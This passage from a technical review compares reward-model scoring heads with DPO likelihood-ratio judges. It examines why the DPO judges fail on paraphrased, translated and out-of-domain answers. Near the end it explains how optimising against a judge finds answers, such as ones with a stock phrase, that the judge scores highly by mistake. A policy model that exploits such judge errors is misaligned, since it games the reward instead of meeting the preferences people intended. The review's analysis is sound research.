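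Each tie counts as half correct, so the accuracy is 0.5. This part of the proof requires neither the assumption about fitting the training pairs nor the limit on step size. It also holds no matter how well the representations encode meaning, because $h_x$ describes the prompt and is the same for both answers.

As training continues, the direction of $u$ approaches that of $u^*$, the shortest vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1. The theorem guarantees that after enough steps, the scoring head correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly, which may not be all of them. In the example, $u^* = (0, 0.5)$, which puts "sure" ahead of "nope" by 0.85. For the agreement task, Razin and colleagues computed $u^*$ from the representations of the untrained models. It correctly ranked every paraphrased pair with instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them with base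 models, so the representations already separated agreement from disagreement across different phrasings.

The tie occurs only when neither answer appeared in training. In the table, the likelihood-ratio judge correctly prefers "yes" to "nope" and "sure" to "no" because each pair contains one word from training.

### Answers with many words

With longer answers, every position in the new answer interacts with every position in the two training answers. The change in reward becomes a double sum:

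$$\Delta r_{\text{ratio}}(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta g \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y^+_{<l}}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y^-_{<l}}\rangle \Big)$$

Here $k$ runs over the tokens of the new answer and $l$ over those of a training answer. For answers of 200 tokens, each sum has 40,000 terms. The inner products compare contexts, meaning the prompt and everything before the token in question. The coefficient $\rho$ compares the tokens themselves. With $z$ standing for either training answer, it is

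$$\rho_{k,l}(z) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = z_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, z_{<l}) - \pi(z_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{w} \pi(w \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(w \mid x, z_{<l})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability the model gives each token at the other token's position. The last measures how much the model's predictions at the two positions overlap.

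The coefficient lies between $-2$ and $2$. When the tokens match, it is never negative, so similarity to the chosen answer raises the likelihood-ratio reward, as it does the scoring head's. When the tokens differ, the coefficient tends to be negative if each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms usually are. In the one-word example, it is 0.47 for "yes" paired with itself and $-0.46$ for "sure" paired with "yes". When the coefficient is negative, more similar contexts make the synonym lose more reward through this term.

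Ranking depends on whether a paraphrase of the chosen answer loses more than a paraphrase of the rejected one. This can't happen with one-word answers, because the term for the rejected answer cancels everything that distinguishes "sure" from "nope". In longer answers, the chosen and rejected words follow different contexts, so the cancellation fails and the row of an unseen token does move. It falls in proportion to the token's probability at each position of the chosen answer, and rises in proportion to its probability at each position of the rejected answer.

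Suppose "certainly" has a probability of 0.10 after "A truthful reply is", from the chosen answer, and 0.04 after "My judgement:", from the rejected one, while "nope" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. If all the contexts have similar representations, the reward for "certainly" falls in proportion to 0.06, the difference between its two probabilities, and the reward for "nope" rises in proportion to 0.03. Training on "yes" over "no" would then favour "nope" over "certainly", which is worse than a tie. With other probabilities the same calculation could favour "certainly", so paraphrases can lose reward under this formula but do not always do so.

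This may help explain why the likelihood-ratio judge ranked almost all paraphrased pairs in the agreement task incorrectly, rather than the half that the theorem would predict. The choice of test sentences probably contributed too. Two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My", and so do both paraphrases of the chosen answers, while the paraphrases of the rejected answers begin with "I". Any penalty the judge learned for an opening "My" therefore applies in full to the paraphrases of the chosen answers, as in the earlier example of summed log ratios. The word "I" occurs in the other two rejected answers, but in the middle ("Considering the statement, I say no"), where it was probably easier to predict and the coefficient is smaller. Razin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Giving both sets of paraphrases the same opening words would show how much of the reversal comes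 from the first word.

The formula also shows why a judge that replies "Yes" or "No" when assessing an answer handles rewording well. The judge always scores the token "Yes", so the tokens match for every chosen answer, and the coefficient lies between 0 and 2. The coefficient for rejected answers lies between $-2$ and 1, so a rejected answer usually lowers the rewards of similar answers but can raise them. As with the scoring head, the answer's wording affects the result mainly through the representation.

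### Familiar answers to new prompts

Im and Li (2024) proved in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* that a judge trained with DPO can generalise well to unseen data, which seems to contradict the theorem. They also train only the output matrix on one-word answers, but their unseen data pairs new prompts with familiar answers. A typical prompt asks whether the model would say a statement such as "I prefer to play it safe".

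They track the reward gap of each pair. The influence of training pair $i$ on the gap for pair $j$ is proportional to

$$s_{ij}\,\langle h_{x_i}, h_{x_j}\rangle$$

where $s_{ij}$ counts shared answers. It is 2 when both pairs have the same chosen and the same rejected answer, and 0 when all four answers differ. If the two answers swap roles, it is $-2$. Training on "yes" over "no" for one cautious statement therefore raises the gap between "yes" and "no" for another cautious statement with a similar representation. If a reckless statement calls for "no" over "yes" and its representation points the opposite way, both factors are negative and the two pairs still help each other.

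The same formula gives Razin and colleagues' result. When the test is "sure" over "nope", $s_{ij} = 0$ for every training pair, and similarity between prompts cannot make up for that. The two theorems describe the same mechanism but differ in what is new at test time.

Im and Li bound the error rate by $2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$ for $K$ values, such as openness or risk aversion, with $Q$ training examples in each of the two clusters per value. Each cluster has fixed answers, and its prompts lie close together in the representation space. With 10 values and 1,000 examples per cluster, the bound is about 0.4%. However, the theorem holds only with a certain probability, and the simplified statement's formula for that probability guarantees nothing until each cluster has more than 100,000 examples, so the experiments are better evidence than the constants. In Llama-3.1-8B, representations of different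 personality traits were nearly orthogonal, as the theory assumes, after Im and Li subtracted a component common to all statements. When they fine-tuned whole networks from three model families, test error rose almost linearly with the number of values, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99.

Real preference data usually falls between the cases the two theorems cover. An answer to a new prompt is a new sequence, but most of its tokens have appeared in training, in other contexts. Razin and colleagues consider unseen answers the more realistic case, which is right for whole answers. Tokens that never appeared in training are much rarer, except when someone translates the answers into another language.

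### Training the representations too

The one-word tie breaks once training can change the prompt's representation. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, analysed this case by treating each hidden representation as a parameter that training can adjust freely. The gradient of the reward gap with respect to $h_x$ is $\beta\,(U_{y^+} - U_{y^-})$, so $h_x$ moves in that direction and the score of every token $v$ before normalisation changes by

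$$\eta g\beta\,\langle U_v,\; U_{y^+} - U_{y^-}\rangle$$

This is the scoring-head formula with output rows replacing answer representations. In the example, where the two sets of vectors are equal, $h_x$ moves by $(0, 0.1)$ and "sure" gets ahead of "nope" by 0.17, the same margin as with the scoring head. The tie therefore depends on freezing the network. A likelihood-ratio judge can learn about synonyms if the synonyms' output rows encode similar meanings.

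*Unintentional Unalignment*, which is mainly about the falling probability of chosen answers, also tested this setting by training three language models with DPO, each on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. When the models learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the unseen tokens that gained most in probability included variants such as lowercase "yes". But when OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The output rows of "No" and "Never" probably share whatever encodes disagreement, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves a direction that has little to do with the intended preference. A scoring head also learns from a difference, so training it on two answers with nearly the same meaning could cause the same problem.

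An output row also captures meaning less precisely than an answer's representation. Each token has the same row in every sentence, whereas $h_{x,y}$ can encode what the whole answer means in reply to the prompt. Both words in "not bad" have negative associations, and only a representation of the phrase can show that it is praise. The likelihood-ratio judge also uses context, through the hidden representation before each token, but its reward still comes from comparing the next token with its alternatives.

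Razin and colleagues say that unfreezing the network leaves their formulas intact but adds terms that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. They trained all parameters in their experiments and still found the predicted weakness, so they conclude that the extra terms do not cancel it. This evidence is indirect because they did not measure the terms. Training the same judge with and without a frozen network and comparing the two on paraphrases would show how much the extra terms help.

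Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, cover all the parameters at once, but with an approximation. They treat the reward gap as a linear function of the parameters near their starting values. Each training pair then has a feature vector $\Phi_i$, the gradient of its gap with respect to every parameter, and DPO becomes logistic regression on these vectors. After training, the gap for a new pair is about

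$$\sum_i A_i\,\langle \Phi_i, \Phi_{\text{new}}\rangle$$

where $A_i$ is the total push from pair $i$ over the whole of training. If training can fit every pair, the direction of the update approaches the one that separates the pairs by the widest margin. This is the same kind of limit that the scoring head approaches, but with gradients as features instead of answer representations.

Sasaki and Sato argue that when the chosen and rejected answers share tokens, much of their gradients cancels. They found that more than 90% of the entries in the feature vectors were near zero in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Cancellation is exact only for words at the start of both answers, because later words follow different contexts. It also removes only what the two answers have in common, so if the chosen answer is both more accurate and more formal, the difference in formality remains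 in $\Phi_i$. Sasaki and Sato studied how to combine separately trained models and did not test paraphrases, so their results do not show how well DPO handles new wording.

Training also changes the network under a scoring head, which the formula for a frozen network leaves out. Each step moves the chosen answer's representation along $u$ and the rejected answer's in the opposite direction. Since $u$ typically starts as random numbers, the first steps can move the representations in directions unrelated to quality.

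### Is the ratio itself to blame?

Two other differences between the judges could explain the weakness to rewording. A likelihood ratio uses the representations of unfinished answers, which may not yet show what the answer means, and it subtracts the log probability under a reference model. Razin and colleagues tested both by training scoring heads on the representations at every token and training likelihood-ratio judges without a reference model. Neither change removed the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of judge. They caution that unfinished answers could still matter when the last word reverses the meaning.

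In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that likelihood-ratio judges can rely on superficial cues, but argue that the problem is the training target rather than the ratio itself. They study judges that score step-by-step reasoning but are trained only on whether the final result was correct. This training constrains the sum of the token rewards but not how that sum is divided among the tokens, so a correct solution that needs a total reward of 2 could get all of it from a formatting phrase at the start. Gao and colleagues instead train the judge at every token, so that the average log ratio up to that point predicts whether the solution will be correct.

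On a model with 600 million parameters, this raised the F1 score for locating errors in reasoning from 27.8 for a DPO judge to 39.1. Accuracy in choosing the best of several complete solutions, which is closer to what a preference judge does, rose less, from 25.1% to 28.1%. The improvement shows that a better target can make token rewards more reliable, at least in reasoning, but the dependence on tokens described by $\rho$ remains. A one-word answer provides only one position to train on. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the method's first step on a frozen network would change the rows of "yes" and "no" and leave "sure" and "nope" tied.

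### When the scoring head follows the wording

The scoring-head formula uses any difference between the chosen and rejected representations, so the head learns from style as well as meaning. Those representations include tone, language and format because language models must encode them to predict text.

We can extend the example with a third number for tone, positive for formal and negative for casual. The judge trains on a formal "yes", $(1, 1, 2)$, preferred over a casual "no", $(1, -1, -2)$. The same step now gives $u = 0.05 \times (0, 2, 4) = (0, 0.1, 0.2)$, which puts twice as much weight on tone as on agreement. A casual "yep" at $(1, 0.8, -2)$ gets a reward of $-0.32$, and a formal refusal at $(1, -0.9, 2)$ gets 0.31. The head wrongly scores the refusal 0.63 higher, even though the agreement value for "yep", 0.8, is close to the value of 1 for "yes".

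More steps on the same pair would not help, because $u^*$ also puts twice as much weight on tone. The shortest vector that separates the training pairs gives more weight to the features that differ most within the pairs, whether or not those features relate to quality. The features come from the pretrained network, and its other biases can carry over too. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit value biases from pretraining.

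The scoring head therefore has an advantage on paraphrases only if the representations of two phrasings of an answer lie close together, or if style does not predict the label in the training data. In the example, adding a second pair with a casual "yes" chosen over a formal "no" would be enough, because the two differences in tone would cancel in the first step and all the weight would go to agreement.

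## Tests on reworded answers and new domains

When researchers train both judges on the same preferences, the scoring head usually generalises better, but the size of its lead depends on the test. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They built judges from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained each on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, whose preferences between chat answers come from GPT-4; HH-RLHF, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness; and Arena, in which users voted between two chatbots. They tested every judge on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

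The two judges performed about equally on familiar data, where the scoring head was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the scoring head was ahead in over 90%. Lin and colleagues found that the likelihood-ratio judge lost 3% accuracy on average under distribution shift, and 7% at most. This judge also did worse when they changed only the prompts, moving from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and when they changed only the answers, by having two versions of Llama 3 reply to the UltraFeedback prompts. When they used each judge to label new answers for further rounds of DPO, the scoring head produced the stronger chat model.

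These tests don't identify the cause. New answers from another language model differ in length, quality and kinds of mistakes as well as wording. Lin and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, using one pass over the data for the scoring heads and two passes at a fifth of the learning rate for the likelihood-ratio judges. Razin and colleagues later used the same number of passes and the same learning rate for both, and built tests that change wording separately from subject.

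### Agreement in unfamiliar words

Their controlled test is the agreement task from the start of this report. It uses 120 prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree for training, plus two paraphrases of each kind for testing. They trained both judges from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

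| Answers | Prompts | Scoring head | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The likelihood-ratio judge judged new statements perfectly when the answers were familiar, which is the case Im and Li's theorem covers. It failed when the answers used new words, even for statements it had trained on. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

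Because each side had only two paraphrases, the shared opening word discussed earlier could alone reverse nearly every pair. The experiment therefore shows that rewording can completely defeat a likelihood-ratio judge, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary answers.

### Chat answers, paraphrased and translated

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained judges from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. One set of judges learned from 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and the other from 1,000 pairs in RewardMATH, a benchmark of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Both kinds of judge reached over 99.3% accuracy on their training pairs.

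Razin and colleagues created a token-level shift by having GPT-4.1 rewrite 200 pairs of UltraFeedback test answers with as little overlap in wording as possible, and translate them into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged that 39 kept their meaning. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged nine. For the judges trained on chat, the new domains were RewardMATH and the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench. For the judges trained on RewardMATH, they counted RewardBench's mathematics as a token-level shift, and its chat and code as new domains.

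| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, head | Accuracy, ratio | Margin, head | Margin, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Chat | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Chat | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Mathematics | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
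| Mathematics | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The margin is the average distance between the two rewards in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards in that test set. It does not depend on which answer the judge prefers. The scoring head had the larger margin in every row, including the row where the chat-trained head was ten points less accurate. A wide margin therefore does not show that a judge is right, although it can make reinforcement learning easier.

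The chat results look different when broken down by the type of rewording.

| Test answers | Scoring head | Likelihood ratio | Head's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% | 64.6% | 10.6 points |
| Paraphrased in English | 68.7% | 57.9% | 10.8 points |
| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 2.9 points |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 5.0 points |

The scoring head lost 6.5 points on paraphrased answers, and the likelihood ratio lost 6.7. The head won every comparison on the paraphrases, but it had also won every comparison on the original answers, so most of its lead does not come from the paraphrasing. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test answers are already a mild token-level shift, because they resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. If so, the gap on familiar data should shrink as the training set grows and covers more wordings. That might explain why Lin and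 colleagues found that the judges performed equally well on familiar data, provided they trained on much more than 2,000 pairs. The full UltraFeedback dataset has about 60,000 prompts.

The translation results are harder to explain if the judge depends on particular words. French replaces nearly every English word, yet the likelihood-ratio judge was more accurate on the French answers than on the English paraphrases, and translation hurt the scoring head more. One possible reason is that a translation keeps the length, order of points, formatting, names and numbers, while a rewrite that avoids the original phrasing may change several of these. Another is that training changes the whole network, so what it learns from English words can carry over to their French equivalents. Comparing the length and formatting of the answers before and after each kind of rewriting would help to distinguish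 these explanations.

Sampling only 200 test pairs gives each accuracy a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over models and seeds does not reduce this error, because every judge saw the same pairs. The ten-point leads are too large to be explained by this error, but the small lead on French could be noise.

### Mathematics, code and the format of solutions

The likelihood-ratio judge trained on chat did better on mathematics and code than on chat, and beat the scoring head by ten points. A judge that relies on surface features should do worse when the subject changes. Razin and colleagues correctly say that their theory gives the head no particular advantage in new domains, but the theory doesn't predict that the head will lose. They leave the reason it lost to future work. The results for individual test sets suggest two different explanations.

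| Training data | Test set | Scoring head | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| Mathematics | Chat, average of four versions | 48.1% | 46.1% |

About three quarters of the likelihood ratio's lead after chat training comes from RewardBench mathematics. *AceMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics, explains that people wrote that test set's correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. The human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a judge can often pick the correct solution without checking any mathematics.

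Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, built RewardMATH to remove this difference. Its correct solutions are GPT-4 rewrites, and a judge must rank each one above nine incorrect solutions that language models wrote, so guessing gives 10%. *AceMath* reports that accuracy on RewardBench mathematics can exceed 95%, while most reward models score around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues used a version of RewardMATH with one incorrect solution at a time. The two chat-trained judges tied on it, so the likelihood ratio lost its lead in mathematics when both solutions came from language models.

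This suggests that its lead came from format. Length is one possible explanation, because the likelihood-ratio reward sums a term for every token. Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that DPO often lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected answers. If the average log ratio were $-0.01$ per token, a solution of 150 tokens would score $-1.5\beta$ and one of 300 tokens $-3\beta$, so the shorter solution would score higher regardless of its content. The scoring head may also have learned from chat to favour detailed answers, which would lead it to prefer the wrong solutions. Neither explanation has direct support, but scoring RewardBench mathematics with a judge that always picks the shorter solution would be a simple check.

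The same confound affects the experiment's most dramatic result, 98.8% against 51.5% after training on RewardMATH. The solutions in RewardBench mathematics are not paraphrases of those in RewardMATH. Humans wrote the correct ones and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, whereas in RewardMATH GPT-4's style marks the correct solutions. A judge that had learned to reward GPT-4's phrasing would therefore tend to prefer the wrong answers. That would be a failure caused by relying on surface features, and it is consistent with the likelihood ratio's fall to chance.

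The scoring head's success is suspicious too. It was slightly more accurate on the shifted solutions than on familiar ones, although the underlying models had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1,000 pairs. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* cites findings that about 20% of the annotations in the dataset behind RewardBench mathematics are wrong, so a judge that followed only correctness would probably disagree with the labels more than 1.2% of the time. The head may rely on a stylistic cue that happens to favor the answer labeled better in both datasets.

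Format does not explain the results on code, because RewardBench's code pairs set a correct program against a buggy version that usually looks almost the same. The likelihood ratio led by 7.6 points after chat training and by 13.6 after mathematics training. It may benefit from scoring each token separately, since an operator that differs between two programs gets its own term in the sum. The same difference affects the scoring head's output only if it changes the representation at the end of the program. Similarly, the false salary stood out among Rafailov and colleagues' token rewards. Dependence on particular tokens could therefore help when one token decides correctness but hurt when wording varies freely.

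*RM-Bench* (2024) contains pairs that could test both explanations. For mathematics and code, it generated several answers to each prompt and used known results or unit tests to separate the correct from the incorrect. In the plainest style, correct mathematics solutions average 319 tokens and incorrect ones 321. If the likelihood ratio still beat the scoring head on these pairs after chat training, length could not be the reason.

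### Must the judge learn to write good answers?

A popular explanation for the gap is that a likelihood-ratio judge is also a language model, and writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one. If the judge can reward good answers only by learning to write them, its task is harder.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) develop a version of this idea in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to explain why training a scoring head and then a language model usually beats DPO, even though both methods start from the same preferences. They prove that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, when the reward models and language models can express the same set of rewards. They argue that in practice the true reward is often a simple function, while the best language model for it is a complicated one. Networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the scoring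 head needs less data.

The experiments used Pythia models and summaries of Reddit posts. The scoring head did better than the likelihood-ratio judge both at ranking held-out pairs and at picking the best of many sampled summaries. A scoring head on a much smaller network picked summaries about as well as one on a large network, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy.

Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where writing is no harder than judging. Normally, they could improve a DPO model with another round of training on its own summaries, ranked by a scoring head. With two-word summaries, this extra round raised the win rate by at most about one point. It also brought no gain when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can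 write it out. Both results match the prediction. However, they measure how well the trained models write, not how accurately a likelihood ratio ranks answers. Two-word summaries also leave little wording for a judge to misread.

Razin and colleagues prove that a likelihood-ratio judge can recognise correct answers without being able to write them. Suppose that the reference model gives all the correct answers to a prompt a total probability of $c$. Multiply the probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then divide all probabilities by the constant $Z$ that makes them add up to one:

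$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z} \times \begin{cases} e^{\delta/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

The reward is $\delta - \beta \ln Z$ for every correct answer and $-\beta \ln Z$ for every incorrect one. The judge therefore ranks every such pair correctly, with a gap of exactly $\delta$. Since $Z$ is at least 1, the total probability of a correct answer is at most

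$$c\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts and $\delta/\beta = 5$, the new model produces one about 148 times in a billion, so it still rarely produces a correct answer even though it judges answers perfectly.

To see whether training produces such a judge, Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt listed the connections among 10 points. The chosen answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer was an ordering of the points that was not. Razin and colleagues trained both judges from Pythia-1B on 1,000 examples and tested them on 200.

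| | Scoring head | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct routes generated | not applicable | 0 |

The likelihood-ratio judge was slightly more accurate than the scoring head, although its language model produced no valid routes for the training or test prompts. Razin and colleagues sampled only one route per prompt, so the model could occasionally produce a valid one, but it was clearly much better at judging routes than at generating them.

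This refutes the claim that a likelihood-ratio judge must learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. It does less damage to the argument of Swamy and colleagues, who claim only that the likelihood ratio is harder to learn from limited data. The theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but only the experiment shows that training can find it. The task may also suit a sum over tokens, because the judge can check separately whether each step of a route follows an existing connection, whereas the quality of a chat answer can rarely be judged one step at a time. With the settings used, about six of the ten connections needed by a random ordering of the 10 points would be missing, so a bad route has many errors that are easy to locate.

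### A more complicated target

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give the data-efficiency argument a mathematical form. Take an answer with two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, whose true reward is $r_1(a) + r_2(a,b)$. Adding up the optimal model's probabilities over every possible $b$ gives its log ratio for the first token:

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = r_1(a) + \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid a)}\big[e^{r_2(a,b)/\beta}\big] - \beta \ln Z$$

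The middle term measures how well the answer is likely to turn out if the reference model writes the rest. The same term appears with the opposite sign at the second token, so it cancels in the reward for the whole answer. The network must still learn it in both places, whereas a scoring head needs to learn only $r_1$ and $r_2$.

This matters if the true reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only $k$ of the $d$ numbers in the representation. The middle term usually depends on many more of them, so the likelihood ratio's target is no longer sparse. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which a scoring head trained on $n$ pairs can estimate reward gaps with squared error of order $(k \ln d)/n$, while no method can bring the DPO judge's error below order $d/n$.

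The proven advantage is narrower than these formulas suggest. Shi and colleagues cite a report that a good reward model on a frozken network can work with only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With $d = 4{,}096$ and 5% of the features in use, $k \ln d$ is about 1,700, so the head would need roughly 2.4 times less data, ignoring constants. The lower bound for DPO also applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, or about 17 million pairs here.

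The head's fast rate also requires a search over small subsets of features. A more practical method guarantees an error of order $\sqrt{(k \ln d)/n}$, but this guarantee is weaker than DPO's $d/n$ once $n$ reaches $d^2$. Developers normally use neither the search nor this method. Razin and colleagues likewise object that the result needs an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method designed for one particular reward.

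Experiments give the general idea some support. Shi and colleagues trained both judges from GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, labelled for either overall quality or safety. The scoring head did better as the number of pairs fell. But a smaller training set also contains fewer wordings, so dependence on particular tokens would produce the same pattern. Varying the number of pairs while keeping the answers' vocabulary fixed would separate the two explanations.

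Shi and colleagues find that either approach can perform better when data is unlimited. If the scoring head can express the true reward but the language model cannot express the optimal policy, training with the head gives results at least as good as DPO. If the limits are reversed, DPO does at least as well. They confirmed both cases on GPT-2 Large by freezing different parts of the networks. They expect the language model to be the weaker link more often, because its target includes the middle term. This claim is about networks of equal size and does not cover paraphrases specifically.

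### Does the reference model make it worse?

The reference model may widen the gap even if it does not cause it. Razin and colleagues found that the gap remained without a reference model, but they tested this on only one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on chat data. Swamy and colleagues made a similar comparison on summaries. The scoring head was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the sum of log probabilities without a reference model, and then the full likelihood ratio.

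Dividing by the reference probabilities therefore seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat on summaries, but most explanations of the gap have to account for the change from a scoring head to a sum over tokens. Both the token-level account and Shi and colleagues' account of a harder target apply to that change. The Hamiltonian test is evidence against a general difficulty with judging. The agreement test is the strongest evidence for dependence on tokens, since all the judges had learned its simple preference perfectly. The two accounts remain hard to distinguish for ordinary chat, where paraphrasing worsened both judges' performance equally.

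### How far scoring heads fall

Scoring heads are not robust to rewording either. In Razin and colleagues' chat experiment, the heads' accuracy above chance was about a quarter lower on English paraphrases than on the original answers, and more than 40% lower on French translations.

*RM-Bench* tests the effect of style by giving each answer in a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. One comparison sets a concise correct answer against a long, formatted, incorrect one. In the chat part, the correct answer in such a pair averages 40 tokens and the incorrect one 489. The reverse comparison, in which the long answer is correct, shows how much the same bias helps a judge. Accuracy averaged over natural pairs combines the cases where the bias hurts with those where it helps.

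In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues transform the inputs of existing benchmarks in ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. They suspect that part of the recent progress on standard benchmarks comes from overfitting. As a remedy, they trained a reward model explicitly to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on a difficult chat portion of RewardBench and also helped with other kinds of transformation.

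Much of a scoring head's weakness to rewording must then come from its training, because the same kind of judge became more robust with a different objective. Developers should also be able to apply this remedy to a likelihood ratio by penalizing the difference between the summed log ratios of two paraphrases. If the likelihood ratio became as robust as the scoring head when both were trained with this penalty, its current disadvantage would come more from its usual training than from its form.

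A judge can become less confident in the better answer without losing accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a ranking reverses. Suppose the score gap between a good and a bad answer falls from 2 to 0.5 when someone reformats them. The preference probability drops from 0.88 to 0.62, but the judge still counts as correct. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss of confidence by comparing each pair's preference probability before and after ten kinds of change. The changes cover noise in users' prompts, such as typing errors, and variations in the style of answers.

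Their effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by its standard deviation across pairs. A judge fails the audit for one kind of change only if the loss is both statistically significant and larger than a limit the user sets. This effect size would suit a comparison of scoring heads with likelihood ratios, because their raw rewards can be on very different scales. When the gaps between rewards are small, multiplying every reward by the same number changes the average loss and its standard deviation by almost the same factor, so the effect size barely changes.

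### Comparisons by other groups

Several teams have found a gap, though two of them share an author, Yong Lin, who worked on both the 2024 comparison and the paper by Razin and colleagues. Swamy and colleagues found the gap independently on summaries, and Shi and colleagues found it on safety data with a small model. None of these other comparisons reworded the same answers, so they support the general finding better than the explanation based on tokens.

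*RMGAP* (2026) compares judges on a different kind of task. Each prompt comes with four answers that vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, but only one answer suits the situation the prompt describes. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a casual, longer one. Style is part of what the judge should assess here, so a judge that always favors the same style cannot succeed.

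The benchmark includes two released judges from the Tulu 3 project that share an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One has a scoring head and the other is a DPO model.

| Task | Scoring head | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, chat | 65.1% | 56.4% |
| Pairs, writing | 62.4% | 56.0% |
| Pairs, reasoning | 59.2% | 54.1% |
| Pairs, safety | 63.9% | 55.0% |
| Pairs, average | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| Best of four answers, average | 39.3% | 31.1% |

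Guessing would give 50% on pairs and 25% on the choice among four, so the likelihood-ratio judge did only slightly better than chance. It seems to have had trouble matching the style of an answer to the request. The scoring head also led at judging whether a style fits, but the comparison does not control for differences in how the developers trained the two judges. *RMGAP* paraphrases the prompts rather than the answers, so it does not test whether a likelihood-ratio judge would treat a reworded answer as the same answer.

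## What happens when the rewards are optimised

A judge with high ranking accuracy can still be a poor target for optimisation. Accuracy covers only pairs already collected, while optimisation searches for the highest-scoring answers, including those the judge scores highly by mistake. Suppose one in 100 answers from a language model contains a stock phrase that earns the top score even though the answer is bad. The phrase appears in about 2% of random pairs, so it can lower the judge's accuracy by at most two percentage points. But if a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer contains the phrase 63% of the time.

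Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of several samples. Reinforcement learning searches further, because it makes high-scoring answers more common and then samples again from the changed model. The scoring head's lead on paraphrases and its wider margins therefore don't show which judge is safer to optimise.

### Measuring over-optimisation

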